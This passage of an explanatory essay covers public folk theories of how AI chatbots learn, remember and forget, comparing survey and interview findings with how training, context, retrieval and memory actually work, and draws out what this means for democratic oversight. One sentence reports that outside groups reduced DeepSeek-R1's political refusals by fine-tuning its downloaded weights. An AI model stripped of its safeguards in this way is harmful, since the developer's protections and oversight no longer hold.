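# What the public believes about how AI systems learn, and what this means for democratic oversight

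## What mental models are, and how AI systems are trained

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) have some idea of how it learns. They may think a chatbot learns facts from every conversation, looks up its answers in a store of documents, or forgets a name when a user tells it to. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction collect these ideas and compare them with how engineers build and train the systems.

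The comparison matters politically because governments now write rules for AI, and citizens in a democracy have a say in what those rules should achieve. Scholars disagree about how much citizens must understand about how AI works to exercise that say well. Older research on household devices complicates the question, since people can use a device correctly even when they misunderstand how it works.

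### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to predict and steer it. The picture can leave out most of the machinery. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose owner doesn't need to understand thermodynamics to work the controls but does need to predict what turning a dial will do to the milk. Researchers in human-computer interaction therefore judge a mental model by how well it serves a particular task. They usually measure this by showing people some of a system's behaviour, asking them to predict the next case, and counting the correct answers. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, thought such prediction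 tasks most promising when followed by interviews.

A folk theory is an informal, often shared explanation of how a system works that people can hold without technical training. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the word "folk" because a group shares the explanation and its members learn it from daily life or from each other. He called it a "theory" because it uses abstractions, which carry over to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker, so a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory at the same time.

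Folk theories are broader than mental models. They include beliefs about motive, such as the belief that a social media company wants something its users do not. Scores on prediction tasks do not measure these beliefs. Researchers collect folk theories through interviews and focus groups, mostly to learn about users' experience rather than to check whether the theories are correct. A catalogue of folk theories therefore does not measure how mistaken the public is.

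Popowski and colleagues tried to bring the two traditions together. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm. Each participant then predicted which of two unseen posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a concept they already knew, when the concept formed a single idea, and when they applied it to posts in the same way as the algorithm. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance. The algorithm's complexity made little difference. Participants could predict some algorithms that ran on a large language model (the text-predicting program behind chatbots), but not some that only counted words.

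So people can predict a system's behavior well without knowing how it works inside. This finding only partly applies to chatbots. A feed shows its ranking on the screen, so a user can check a guess in seconds. A chatbot shows very little about what happens to a conversation afterwards, so a mistaken idea about what it keeps can go untested for years.

### The thermostat as a valve

Kempton studied how people understand the thermostat, the dial on the wall that controls a home furnace. Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then 12 people in more depth about heating, and inferred two theories from what they said. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room at the setting. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting releases more heat per minute. Heating engineers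 consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so setting the dial to 85°F doesn't warm a cold house to 68°F any faster than setting it to 68°F.

The fullest version of the valve theory came from a well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill said he could not describe technically how a thermostat works, but when Kempton asked how it works in relation to what he did with it, he at once compared it to stepping on a gas pedal. He thought the temperature stays steady when the person at the dial finds the setting at which the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out. Bill remembered his parents' furnace going on and off by itself at night, which the valve theory cannot explain, so he supposed that their thermostat was a more sophisticated kind. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had probably gone back to using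 the dial as before. Three other people reported that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the dial to heat the house faster.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he based this on only 12 informants, two of whom gave the theory in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up quicker with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the share who would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which questions about similar devices came first. A single survey question may therefore not measure a folk theory reliably.

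The valve theory leads to sensible action more often than an engineer might expect. It implies that a house needs a higher setting in colder weather, and many houses do, because draughts and uneven heating leave the outlying rooms cold. It also implies that a high setting gets a person warm sooner. This can be true even though the air heats no faster. When the air reaches the right temperature, clothes, walls and furniture are still cooler, so someone who has come in from the cold still feels chilled, and overshooting for a while makes up for that. Finally, the theory implies that a lower setting burns less fuel. It does, but for a different reason, which is that a cool house loses less heat through its shell than a warm one.

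Even the supposedly correct feedback theory can mislead people about fuel use. One informant's husband reasoned from it that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must work so hard to reheat the house in the morning. He was wrong because he had no theory of heat loss to go with his theory of the switch. The saving is obvious to people who hold the valve theory. Kempton warned that converting them to the feedback theory might take away their reason for turning the heat down at night, which would do far more harm than the valve theory's own faults. The valve theory leads people to adjust the dial needlessly and to waste fuel when they forget to turn it back.

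Experts still call the valve theory wrong. According to Kempton, this is because an engineer can reach the full account by adding detail to the feedback theory, whereas a person with the valve theory has to abandon it first. Whether a theory can be extended in this way is a reasonable test for people who will design thermostats, but a poor one for people who only use them.

The study's evidence linking people's theories to their behaviour is weak. Kempton had hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses and compared two of them. In one, the setting changed around waking, meals and bedtime; in the other, it changed at least hourly whenever someone seemed to be awake, as one would expect of people who treat the thermostat as a valve. But Kempton had no interviews with these households, and conceded that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern.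 *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* later covered a year of records from 47 flats. In 24.5% of them, the residents barely or never touched the controls, so their behaviour gives no clue to their theory.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Bill called himself ignorant although he held a detailed theory. People more often make the opposite mistake and believe they understand how something works in more depth than they do. This tendency is called the illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil established it in 2002, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes step by step.

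Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For each of four items, they wrote a causal explanation that connected each step to the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

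The ratings fell once people had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers later calculated from two of the original studies that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.49), a moderate shift that leaves the ratings before and after overlapping a good deal. Psychologists have since found the illusion in children, in experts, and in people's ratings of how well they understand the consequences of policy proposals. Schooling does not reliably prevent it. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday topics.

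Researchers have not settled why people overestimate their understanding. One proposal is that they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. The paper traces overconfidence to this double meaning, since people can mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing its mechanism. Fluent chatbot users are obvious candidates for the same mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, though this forecast is not based on measurement. For survey research, this already means that a respondent's claim to understand AI, or not to, is weak evidence of what that person knows.

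### One sentence in a chatbot

Suppose a user asks an AI system, "My daughter is allergic to peanuts. What cake can I bake for her birthday?" The answer depends mostly on training that took place months earlier.

The large language model behind the chatbot is a program whose output depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, engineers run the model over an enormous collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the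 whole collection. Lin describes the result as a lossy, biased compression of the text. It holds regularities about allergies, cakes and the wording of recipes, along with some passages that the model can reproduce word for word, especially boilerplate and famous texts.

After pretraining alone, a model might continue a user's question with three more questions, as text on a web forum might. Fine-tuning makes it answer. Engineers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also train it on signals derived from people's preferences between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining. Lin insists on this point because many people picture fine-tuning as a removable filter over a neutral core.

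Some AI systems also use filters that are separate from the trained model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, avoids certain political topics partly because of its training and partly because software on the company's servers interrupts or overwrites its replies. Independent groups have reduced the refusals by fine-tuning the downloaded weights. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot tell how much of a refusal comes from the weights and how much from a filter.

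Once training ends, the company freezes the weights and releases the product. The user's sentence about peanuts arrives only after that. Software places it in the context, the text the model receives when it answers, together with the company's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. None of this changes the weights. If the user writes "Make it chocolate" three messages later, the new recipe can still avoid peanuts because the software sends the earlier sentence again along with the new one. The context has a maximum length, and a sentence that drops out of it has no further effect unless the product has saved it somewhere else.

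The chatbot may also search the web. In this process, called retrieval, software runs the search and copies passages from the pages it finds into the context. The reply can then include a recipe published that morning, although the weights are months old and do not change.

Many products also have an external memory, meaning notes, logs or documents stored outside the weights that software gives to the model when needed. For example, the product might save a note that the user's daughter has a peanut allergy. If the user later asks about party snacks in a new conversation, the software can add the note to the context so that the model suggests snacks without peanuts. This looks like learning to the user, but the weights have not changed.

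The sentence can reach the weights only through later training. The company may log the conversation and, depending on its policies and the user's settings, include it in the data for a later training run. That run changes the weights of a future version, with the peanut allergy as one line among an immense number. A user who believes that chatbots learn from what people tell them may therefore be right about a future model, even though the conversation does not change the weights of the model they are using.

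No widely used chatbot is known to have closed that gap by late 2026. Lin describes the weights as fixed during ordinary use and lists persistent online learning among the things current models lack. Outsiders cannot rule out exceptions, because companies reveal little about their training schedules. A company could also shorten the delay by training on recent logs and releasing new weights often.

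Outside chatbots, a machine learning model may have to keep learning as new data arrives. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning methods on data from the manufacturer Bosch, where models that support machine maintenance must learn 25 product configurations over five years. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often infeasible, so the model has to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on the earlier ones. Engineers call this loss "forgetting" and try to prevent it, so they use the word differently from a person who asks a chatbot to forget something. The continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning.

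### Four distinctions

Lin separates four pairs or groups of things that everyday talk about AI runs together.

In pretraining, a model's objective is to predict the next token, but the system people use also has instructions, search, tools and filters, which can matter as much as the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with the model. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then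 combined their assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

The learned distribution also differs from any single output, because the model assigns probabilities to many possible replies and the user sees only one. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks less likely tokens, so the same question about cake can produce a sponge recipe one time and a pavlova recipe the next. A screenshot of an alarming reply shows that the system can produce it, but measuring how often it does so takes many trials.

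Information can be stored in a model's weights, in its context or in external memory, and it lasts for a different length of time in each. Lin suggests asking where a product stores a piece of information, how it reuses it, and under what policy, rather than asking "does the model remember me?"

The final distinction is between competence, which is what a system can reliably do, and agency, which is whether it has beliefs, wishes or intentions. If the chatbot replies "I'll remember that!" to the news about the peanuts, the reply is apt English but poor evidence that the software has saved a note. Lin also denies that current systems have unified beliefs, human-like understanding or consciousness. That claim is stronger and more contestable, and the distinction is useful without it, since one can measure how well a system does a task without deciding whether it has an inner life.

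### What oversight asks of citizens

In the democratic oversight of AI, citizens set the aims of policy, choose or remove the people who make the rules, and report failures. The knowledge that might help them differs for each task.

Setting aims is largely a matter of values. Deciding whether companies may train on private conversations means weighing privacy against better products, and knowing the formula for the training penalty does not help with that. But it may help a good deal to know that saving a conversation and training on it are separate acts, which a law can treat separately. A citizen who thinks every chat changes the model immediately may demand a ban on something that does not happen and overlook the saved conversations.

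To choose and remove rule-makers, voters need some way to tell whether the rules work. Someone with a wrong theory of how a thermostat works still notices when the room is cold. Voters get no such signal about what a company has done with its logs. They depend on auditors, journalists and political opponents to find out, so they may mostly need to know whom to believe. They, or the people they rely on, must also notice when a rule doesn't address the problem it was meant to solve. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* filed citations that an AI system had made up, courts began to demand disclosure and certification. Lin observes that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in the abstract, although the danger was fabricated sources.

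Reporting a failure can take very little technical knowledge. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. To bring such a complaint, a customer has to know the chatbot's answer, the correct information, and which company ran the service. Failures of memory are harder to spot. A user who assumes that chatbots keep everything forever will see no failure to report if a detail they deleted turns up in a new conversation.

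## What people believe about how AI learns

Years before chatbots became popular, researchers asked people what they thought determined the posts in their social media feeds. Many users didn't know that software chooses which posts they see and in what order. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied how Facebook users reacted when they found out. Participants had often assumed that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them. They were most upset to learn that they had missed posts from close friends and family.

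Eslami and colleagues contacted the participants again two to six months later. Most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before they knew about the algorithm, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

People who know an algorithm is at work form folk theories about it, as Michael DeVito and two co-authors reported of Twitter users in 2017. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, and the participant arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform determined who would see a post. Most people produced a ranked list or a rough flowchart. The interviewer then offered cards with factors from earlier research, such as the time of posting, and the participant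 revised the arrangement.

The theories drew on several sources at once, some from using the platform and some from outside it. Some people changed their theories much more readily than others. An interview like this may therefore record a theory that the participant is still forming as they talk.

Researchers in Germany interviewed 30 internet users and identified five folk theories, which they labelled economic orientation, personal interaction, popularity, categorization and algorithmic thinking. They turned these into 19 statements, staying close to the interviewees' own explanations, and surveyed 331 people, with quotas for age, gender and education. All the theories except algorithmic thinking were common in this wider group. The researchers thought algorithmic thinking was probably less common because it rests on inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do, but at least one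 inaccurate theory about chatbots has become popular.

### What Americans said in 2025

The main figures on chatbots come from a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a policy organisation, ran with Tavern Research in August 2025. They released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay by someone not involved in the survey, discusses the questions about how AI works. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one.

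| Question | Main answers and the share choosing each |
|---|---|
| What do AI chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%); play video games (5%); control robots (5%); manage spreadsheets (4%) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%); programmers wrote down rules (33%); people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What happens when it replies? | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%); it guesses the next words from patterns it learned (28%); it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%); a human in the background writes each answer (6%) |
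| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up (51%); it creates images in its mind (21%); too many questions overwhelm it (18%) |

Nearly everyone knew what chatbots do, but far fewer chose the answer closest to pretraining, and even fewer chose word prediction as the way a chatbot replies.

Most of the wrong answers assume that somebody deliberately put rules, typed-in answers, scripts or database entries into the machine. A person who pictures AI this way would expect a false reply to come from a faulty entry, which the company could find and correct. A language model's weights contain no such entry, although the error might come from a web page that the chatbot retrieved. The essay raises a different concern, that people who think AI looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but counting how many people hold a belief cannot show whether it affects their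 trust.

Frequent chatbot users were more likely than non-users to know that AI learns from large amounts of text. But when asked how it replies, only 27% of regular users chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same shares as in the whole sample. Slightly fewer users than non-users knew what a hallucination is (49% against 52%).

These last gaps are too small to be meaningful. Weighting the answers to match the population reduces precision, so the survey's margin of error is ±3.2 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 940 people. The margin is wider for users alone. The data therefore can't show that using chatbots makes people less informed, but they make it unlikely that regular use teaches many people how chatbots produce replies. This is unsurprising, since a chat window shows only the reply.

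People rate their own knowledge more generously. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Most said they had a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI, and few claimed to be advanced or expert. Their answers could reflect the illusion of explanatory depth again. They could also be fair self-assessments if people count knowing what a chatbot does as a basic understanding, a standard that 86% of the Searchlight sample met.

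### Super searchers, libraries and magic

Interviews may help explain such answers. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about privacy and asked them to explain and draw what happened to their messages. The users gave three accounts of how ChatGPT produces a reply.

Eight people described what the researchers call a "super searcher". One thought ChatGPT breaks a message down, picks out keywords, searches a database for them and tries to combine the results into an answer. Others in this group thought it also uses rules to match keywords to data, or that people help write the replies. One thought the database also contains other users' conversations.

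Six people, all with technical backgrounds, gave roughly the account an engineer would, in which a single trained model produces the reply word by word, with an element of chance. Four others knew only that a message goes in and an answer comes out. One of them called what happens in between "some kinds of magic I don't know", and another said, "I just use it. I mean, I never thought about that before."

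Zhang and colleagues also asked how ChatGPT improves over time, and people's answers did not always match their accounts of how it replies. Four of the people who pictured a super searcher expected users' messages to become training data, which by default they did. One person who understood word-by-word generation thought messages were used only to show whether users liked the replies. A person can therefore be wrong about how a chatbot answers but right about what the company does with the conversation. Knowing what the company does is more useful for many policy questions, such as whether companies need consent to train on private chats.

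Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study where such accounts come from. The participants' folk theories covered three areas: where chatbots get their knowledge and how they work, what characteristics they have, and what users can expect of them. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by trying chatbots out and drawing conclusions, and by comparing them with familiar objects. Their theories then shaped how they used the chatbots. The vocabulary of the field is therefore one source of folk theories, and "learning" is a word that everyone already associates with pupils and teachers. (Other researchers have studied the public's metaphors for AI as a subject in their own right.)

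*Where Information Comes From*, a report by CNTI, an organisation that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Others thought chatbots gather data from sources such as Google and YouTube. Interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot processes information, so they used words for what people do, such as "thinking" and "reading".

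According to CNTI, some interviewees used these words only as shorthand, but many assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and so its answer reflected them accurately. This belief is more specific than a general tendency to see AI as human, and anyone can check it by opening the link. Few interviewees did so every time, and one said there was no need because "you can always double check if you want to".

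*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined where people think their data goes. The researchers had 21 Americans aged 18 to 62 try to book a hotel, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants entered made-up personal details, stopped before submitting the booking, and drew the path of the information while thinking aloud.

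The drawings for Gemini fell into four groups. Four people saw Gemini as a key player that handles the booking itself and exchanges data with Google. Four saw it as a medium through which they dealt with Google. Four saw Gemini and Google as the same thing (the "representation model"). The other nine saw Gemini as an agent that passes their request directly to the hotel service, and they left Google as a company out of their drawings.

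With ChatGPT, all 21 people drew the agent model, so OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, was missing from every account of where the data went. This matters for oversight because someone who wants to complain about what happened to their data must first know which company had it. The task may have encouraged the omission, since Expedia was a visible part of the booking and OpenAI was not. Wang and colleagues also found that participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, which they attribute to its simpler mental model. But they acknowledge that Google's reputation also affected the answers, and a study of 21 people can't separate the two influences. The four models don't cover training, so someone could draw every company correctly and still believe that programmers wrote each reply.

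### Learning from one's own corrections

People who correct a chatbot often see it improve at once, and some conclude that they have taught it something. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues believed that ChatGPT had a model personalised to her, because its replies had become much better during a conversation. Another hesitated to share her account in case other people's messages spoiled her model's training.

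The improvement was real, but it probably came from the earlier messages in the context and not from any change to the weights. (What people expect a chatbot to keep once the conversation is over is a separate question.)

Eight participants thought that the company used their messages to measure the quality of replies. They believed the system learns which replies satisfied users and produces more like them. Some imagined that it stores good replies and reuses them when somebody asks a similar question. Using messages to judge quality resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, but these participants tended to assume that the content of their messages was not used in training. One couldn't see how a zip code in her message could appear in a later reply, although a model can memorise details from its training text.

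Car owners have similar beliefs. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of cars that partly steer themselves, 12 of whom drove Teslas. One driver's car kept jerking at the gravel road to his home. Each time, he pressed a button that sends a short recording to the company's engineers. Eventually a software update arrived, and the car handled the road better. He credited his repeated reports, but with some doubt: "I guess just over time".

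He may have been right. The company could have used his recordings or those of thousands of other drivers, or changed something unrelated. The car didn't show him what happened to his reports. Perry and Ammari found that most of the drivers had never tried to send structured feedback, so even a correct theory of how the car learns would have applied to little feedback from them.

Another driver, like the people in the focus groups, reasoned from the name of the technology. He had noticed that his car had trouble on long, empty roads in Montana and North Dakota, and supposed that it needs constant input to adjust because it is "a machine learning device". He seems to have confused training, when a model needs a great deal of data, with driving, when the car needs only enough information from its sensors to steer.

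The belief that people can train a system by using it is more accurate for some products than others. Perry and Ammari describe earlier research on the music service Spotify, in which some users saw the algorithm as a social being that watched them and others saw it as a machine they could train. The second view is a fair description of a service that adjusts its recommendations to what each person plays. People who apply the same idea to a chatbot are generalising from a product for which it is accurate.

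### What a survey question can measure

The interviews give some reason to doubt the survey figures. The Searchlight answers about what happens when a chatbot replies add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people who did not know. The interviewee who had never thought about how ChatGPT works would have had to choose one of the four options, and the survey would have counted her choice as a belief. Some of the 45% who chose the database may hold that theory firmly, but others may have chosen it because they recognised the word. Some of the super searchers combined a database, rules and human helpers in their explanations, but the survey offered these as alternatives.

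The easiest question gives a rough idea of how many answers are noise. Between 4% and 5% of respondents chose each of the three absurd descriptions of what chatbots do, such as playing video games. If careless clicking explains most of these answers, it probably also explains much of the 6% who said that a human in the background writes each answer. According to the essay, this belief was about equally common in every demographic group, as we would expect from careless clicking, but careless clicking can't explain the 45%.

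A harder problem is that the answer the survey scores as wrong is now partly right. Many chatbots search the web or a company's documents before they reply. Lin reports that adding retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, by 32.6% to 49.0%. He also cites user research in which people confused generating text with searching for it, so the misconception is real. But someone who has watched a chatbot search and list its links has good reason to say that it looks things up. The survey option is still wrong that the chatbot finds the "exact answer", since the model composes a reply from what the search returns, but probably few respondents gave the word "exact" much weight.

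Zhang and colleagues did their research in 2023, when ChatGPT usually replied without searching. The super-searcher theory has since become more accurate, though the people who held it may have learned nothing new. Repeating the same survey question could therefore mislead in either direction. More people might choose the database answer because they had observed newer products accurately, and fewer might choose it because they had picked up a slogan about word prediction from the news.

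The options about learning to write have a similar flaw. Chatbots don't store typed-in answers to millions of questions, but fine-tuning does rely partly on answers that people wrote. The 23% who chose stored answers mistook one stage of training for all of it. Even the 33% who chose rules might have been thinking of the standing instructions that companies add to each conversation, though these come after the model has learned to write.

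The answer that the survey scores as correct is also incomplete because it leaves out everything around the model, and people who know about training can draw wrong conclusions from that knowledge. Lin gives the AI policies of academic publishers as examples. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warn that some models have training data only up to a certain date and may therefore give an incomplete picture. The people who wrote these policies would probably have correctly answered the Searchlight question on how AI learns. Their warning is true of a model's weights, but a system that searches current sources may not have the problem.

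Even carefully written questions can be flawed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) includes comprehension questions for participants who had just received an explanation of how language models work. One question asks how models generate text, and the best option is "By repeatedly predicting the next most likely word". The wrong options include copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. Another question asks how models typically select the next word. The best option is to choose among several of the most probable words, and always taking the most probable one counts as wrong. A participant who took "most likely word" literally would therefore get the second question wrong. These questions also test whether people absorbed the explanation, not what they believed before it.

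Experts do not always agree on the correct answers to questions about how AI works. CNTI says chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, "not based on reasoning", while Lin says current models can do multistep reasoning in limited domains. Scoring "it reasons about the question" as a misconception in a survey would mean taking a side in this disagreement.

Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people ask a chatbot to do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) does this with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The team defined eight kinds of misconception that show up in the wording of a request, had language models flag likely cases, and checked the results by hand. Of the 754 conversations they checked, 450 contained at least one possible misconception.

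That is 60% of conversations the software had already picked out as suspicious, so it doesn't measure the share of programmers who misunderstand their tools. Requests are also ambiguous evidence, because someone who asks a chatbot to do something it can't do may believe that it can, or may just be checking whether it can. The chatbots' replies may be one reason misconceptions last. The chatbots explicitly refused in only a minority of cases. In others they hedged, or offered an alternative without explaining why, so the user had little chance to find out that the request rested on a mistake.

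A better survey might use the prediction tasks that Mueller and colleagues recommended for studying mental models. Respondents could read about a user who tells a chatbot that a local shop has moved, then predict whether a stranger who asks the same chatbot the next day will get the new address. They could also choose "I don't know" and rate how sure they are. The right answer would depend on the product, so the question would have to specify one. The responses would show whether people think one conversation changes the system for everyone, which none of the four questions in the Searchlight table covers.

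Answers to simpler survey questions also depend on wording. About 30% of Searchlight's respondents used AI chatbots at least sometimes, while 46% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents used AI tools at least weekly. These figures don't contradict each other, because "AI tools" is a broader term than "AI chatbots" and the two organisations recruited people differently. For the same reasons, it is risky to compare one survey's "users" with another's.

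### Age, education and country

In the Searchlight data, college graduates were more likely than people without degrees to know that AI learns to write from large amounts of text. They were also more likely to know what "hallucination" means, and white-collar workers did better on that question than blue-collar and service workers. Gen Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards) most often chose the right answer on how AI learns. Older people tended to say that programmers wrote the rules.

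For most of the older respondents' lives, programmers did write the rules for the software that people used at home and at work. Their answer, like the valve theory of the thermostat, applies what people know about one kind of machine to another that looks similar. However, *How do people think AI works?* compares groups one characteristic at a time, and younger people may also use chatbots more, so it can't show whether age itself, schooling or experience makes the difference.

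There is less evidence comparing countries, and little of it concerns training. *What is an algorithm?* compares how 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States answered an open question about algorithms. People in both countries understood that algorithms work automatically. Americans gave more associations that the researchers class as cognitive rather than behavioural. Neither group described itself as playing an active part in what the algorithm did, and Americans used even more passive language than Germans. This contrasts with the driver who kept reporting the gravel road, but he was answering questions about his own car. People may see themselves as more active when they talk about a machine they control than when they define an abstract word.

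CNTI's interviewees in the United States and India had the same trouble explaining how a chatbot works. They differed mostly in what they thought of other sources of information. The Indian interviewees all disliked television news, and many saw chatbots as neutral collectors of information that let them escape the bias of the mainstream media. Two Americans held similar views, and one said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". CNTI warns against using its interviews to estimate how common a view is, so they do not show that Indians in general trust chatbots more than Americans do. The belief that chatbots are neutral depends on a gap in people's knowledge of training, because, as CNTI points out, the models learned largely from the same media that these interviewees wanted to avoid.

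## What people expect an AI to forget, and what unlearning does

People had ideas about deletion before they had chatbots. *If I press delete, it's gone* (Murillo, Kramm and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 22 people in Germany about what happens when they delete an email or a social media post. The researchers, who worked at Google, asked each person to draw the process while thinking aloud. They also asked seven data deletion specialists what ordinary users would benefit from knowing.

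Four of the 22 people described only what they saw on the screen. They ticked an email, pressed delete, and the email was gone. The other 18 also thought about servers or "the cloud", and most of them expected deletion there to take a while. One imagined that the company moves the data to a second, "trash" server, and didn't know what happened to it after that. Another said, "I think that no data is really deleted."

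The specialists listed six things worth knowing. Many interviewees touched on two of them, that something happens on servers (18 people) and that it takes time (16). Seven mentioned backups, and seven mentioned other people's copies. Only one mentioned that companies often begin by removing the link between the data and the person. The same interviewee was the only one to mention derived information, meaning what a company has worked out from the data. The specialists gave the example of someone who deletes a song from a playlist while the service's profile of their musical taste stays the same.

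Derived information is the item on the list closest to AI, since a model's weights are derived from its training data. But one person in 22 probably underestimates how many people understand the idea, because Murillo and colleagues counted what people happened to mention in an interview about email and social media. If asked, some of the other 21 might have agreed that a music service would still have what it had inferred about their taste.

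### What people think a chatbot remembers

For *Ghost of the past* (2024), Zhang, Ye and colleagues interviewed 40 people on a Chinese university campus, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Only five understood how chatbots carry saved notes into later conversations. Even some frequent users thought a chatbot's memory was limited to a single conversation, or that other users might share it.

In a follow-up study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers interviewed 18 Chinese users, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example, and found four mental models.

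Some people saw memory as a buffer that holds one conversation and empties when they close the window. They started a new chat when the chatbot got stuck on a bad instruction. Others saw memory as an addition to the training data. One asked whether the company takes old chats, labels them again and puts them into the model, and worried about this happening "from the very beginning". A third group thought that the chatbot actively processes what users tell it. One supposed that it analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory". The rest admitted that they didn't know how memory works. Even an AI researcher among the interviewees had never used the feature.

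The buffer theory describes the context well, and it was nearly the whole truth about ChatGPT before the product had a memory. It fails when the software saves notes, because a personal detail can then reappear in a new chat that the user opened to get rid of it. The training-data theory confuses these notes with later training on conversation logs, though the worry behind it is reasonable. The interviewee who imagined a separate store was the most accurate. Zhang, Ma and colleagues do not report how many people held each model, and their interviewees were all under 30, so the study shows the range of beliefs but not which is most common.

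The products give users limited help in working this out. According to OpenAI's help page from January 2026, reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT may save details without being asked, although the company trains it not to do this with sensitive ones. At that time users could read the saved entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had made a "Memory Summary" the default. The summary does not show the specific entries, so users have less information for checking their theories of what ChatGPT remembers.

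*Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. One interviewee was sure that the provider keeps a copy of everything. Others felt more in control, especially of how the companion saw them. Both views can be right, since changing what a companion brings up in conversation does not erase the company's records.

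### What people expect deletion to reach

The best figures on deletion come from *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Britain of 211 people who used a chatbot at least monthly. Respondents saw unbranded mock-ups of a settings page and said what they thought each control would do.

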